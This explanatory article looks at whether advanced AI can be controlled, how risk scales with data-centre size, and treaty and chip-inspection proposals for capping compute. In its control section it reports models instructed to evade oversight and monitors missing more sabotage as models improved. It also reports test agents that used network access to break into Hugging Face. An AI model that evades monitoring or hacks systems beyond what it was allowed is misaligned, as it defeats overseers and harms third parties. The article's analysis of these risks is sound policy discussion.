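Outside mathematics, checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, or harder. Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, and a claim that a drug is safe in the long run takes years to test, no matter how intelligent its source. Software falls in between. Tests can show that a program does what its user wants on the inputs they cover, but they can't rule out a hidden back door that some other input would trigger. A program that reads two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in a trillion. A formal proof could cover all of them if someone could write down exactly what the program must never do, but nobody can do that for a requirement like "don't harm the company".

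### Does that put the models beyond control?

A model can be hard to understand and still be controllable, but it would be a bad sign if overseers missed more sabotage as models improved. Astra's results suggest that they do, and are the best evidence so far for the claim that people could lose control. That evidence is limited because it comes from one company's comparison of two models that were instructed to evade oversight.

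Kokotajlo thinks the claim already holds. CBS News quotes him as saying that the companies "can't even align or control their AIs today". This is fair in the sense that no developer can rule out a serious failure, but it would be too strong if it meant that the models usually disobey, because hundreds of millions of people get more or less what they ask for every day. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Common Dreams reports a figure of 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist. Both figures are informed opinions, with no calculation behind them that an outsider could check.

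Control can also improve. OpenAI now uses outside tools to monitor all of Astra's work for misbehaviour, which it says takes significant computing power. But the overseers in such a system are mostly other models, which people also have to trust. Kokotajlo also points out that successful control would raise a different problem, because fully obedient superintelligences would give enormous power to the few people they obeyed.

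The strong form of the fifth claim, that people *could not* understand or control such a system, remains unproven. Nobody has a system that beats people in every field, so nobody can test whether people could control one. The evidence does support the weaker but still worrying claim that people now rely on models they can't fully explain, and that one of the better ways of monitoring those models got worse in 2026.

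### Does danger grow with the data centre?

There are good reasons to expect size to matter somewhat. Large sites tend to produce the most capable models first. If AI speeds up AI research, as Wang expects, those sites would also benefit most, and people would have less time to react.

Running more copies of the same model also makes incidents more frequent, so a failure rate that seems negligible in a trial can be intolerable at a large site. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in a million hours of work. A hundred copies would cause one such incident about every 14 months. Half a million copies, a plausible number for Colossus 2, would cause one every two hours.

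But a large site's head start doesn't last. The table shows the hardware needed to train a model as capable as Grok 4 in 90 days, running at 35 per cent of peak 8-bit speed. The figures are based on Grok 4's training compute and the assumption that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year.

| Years after Grok 4 | H100-equivalents | GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93,000 | 510 |
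| 3 | 3,400 | 19 |
| 5 | 380 | 2 |

If methods improved only twofold a year, the job would still need just 16 racks after five years. The real savings could be smaller than in either case, because some discoveries save much less on small runs than on large ones. But even if the trend held only roughly, a medium-sized company could do today's frontier training in a building that wouldn't stand out from the air.

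Most people who want a capable model don't have to train one. Some developers publish their weights, and in October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these *open models* trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may be wider on real work than on benchmarks, since it is easier to catch up on a known test. Still, with a lag of months, an ability that first appears at one of the largest sites will probably soon be available to anyone with a good server, since a trillion weights in 4-bit format fit into the memory of seven H100 GPUs.

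The danger spreads when open models gain the same abilities, and it also becomes harder to control. OpenAI can watch what Astra does with tools because Astra runs on computers that OpenAI controls, but nobody can monitor every private copy of an open model or recall its weights after discovering a flaw. The best argument for worrying about large sites is probably that they reach new abilities first, and the delay before everyone else follows gives defenders time to prepare. According to OpenAI, Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Software companies would much rather learn of those flaws months before an open model can find them.

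A model's danger also depends on what it can reach and what it is trying to do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used their network access to break into Hugging Face, so existing models can do harm without a larger data centre. The following month, OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, evidently because it considered the same model acceptable in one computing environment and too risky in another. A data centre running only protein-folding programs could be ten times the size of either environment and pose no risk of this kind.

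Size therefore affects when a dangerous ability first appears and how many copies of a system can use it. It is very weak evidence of whether a particular site is dangerous today.

### Proposals to cap or monitor large sites

Many proposals would nevertheless regulate size, because governments can count chips much more easily than they can measure a model's intentions. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²², and bring every group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection. MIRI argues that governments should prevent superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe.

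The two limits fit together because a group of chips too small to require registration could hardly break the cap. At 35 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take almost three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while Colossus 2, as it was at the end of November, could reach it in about 16 minutes. The cap is also very strict. It would have allowed the training of GPT-3 but not GPT-4, which took about 20 times as much computation as the cap permits. People could still use existing models.

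Better training methods would weaken such a cap. If training became three times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years achieve as much as 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP does today, which is more than it took to train GPT-4. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban is probably the draft's weakest part, because a better training method may begin as an idea in somebody's head, and policing ideas would mean watching scientists closely. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist.

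The American proposals are less detailed. In September Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would ban developing and deploying such systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. Sanders defends these measures and his moratorium on data centres by citing scientists who fear that AI will escape human control, whereas local moratoriums are based on concerns about power and water.

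A moratorium on new data centres would be a clumsy way to prevent superintelligence. If it allowed owners to replace old chips, the owner of a site full of H100s could switch to Rubin chips and get four to five times the computing speed from the same electricity. It would also block data centres meant for hospital software or video. However, it would be simple to enforce because a building site is hard to hide, and it would slow the growth in the number of copies of an AI system. A ban on superintelligence itself would address the concern directly, but it needs a definition that a court can apply, and nobody has agreed on a threshold.

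The usual objection to all of these is that China would carry on. Fithian's answer is to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate a deal with China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, supports a temporary global pause and argues that China is worried about the same risk. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing as China, so a short American pause wouldn't immediately give China the lead, though a long one might. China's tenth of the world's AI computing came to roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, more than Colossus 2 has now, although it is spread over many sites and owners. Supporters of AI also object that a pause would delay cures and other discoveries, which is a real drawback even if nobody can say how large it is.

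Any agreement would need a way to catch cheats. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The owner would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints match the records. The inspectors wouldn't need to examine many:

chance of catching a cheat = 1 − (1 − p)^k

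If 1 per cent of a site's chips were doing undeclared work, a random inspection of 300 chips would catch at least one of them 95 per cent of the time, whether the site had 50,000 chips or 500,000.

This works only if the chips keep accurate records and the inspectors know where all of them are. The chips would need tamper-resistant software that today's chips mostly lack, and companies would want proof that inspectors couldn't steal their model weights. Satellites could find a hidden gigawatt site but not 17 hidden H100s, which use about as much power as a few electric ovens. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factories, but finding chips already sold would be much harder, because companies will have bought more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if sales keep growing at their recent rate.
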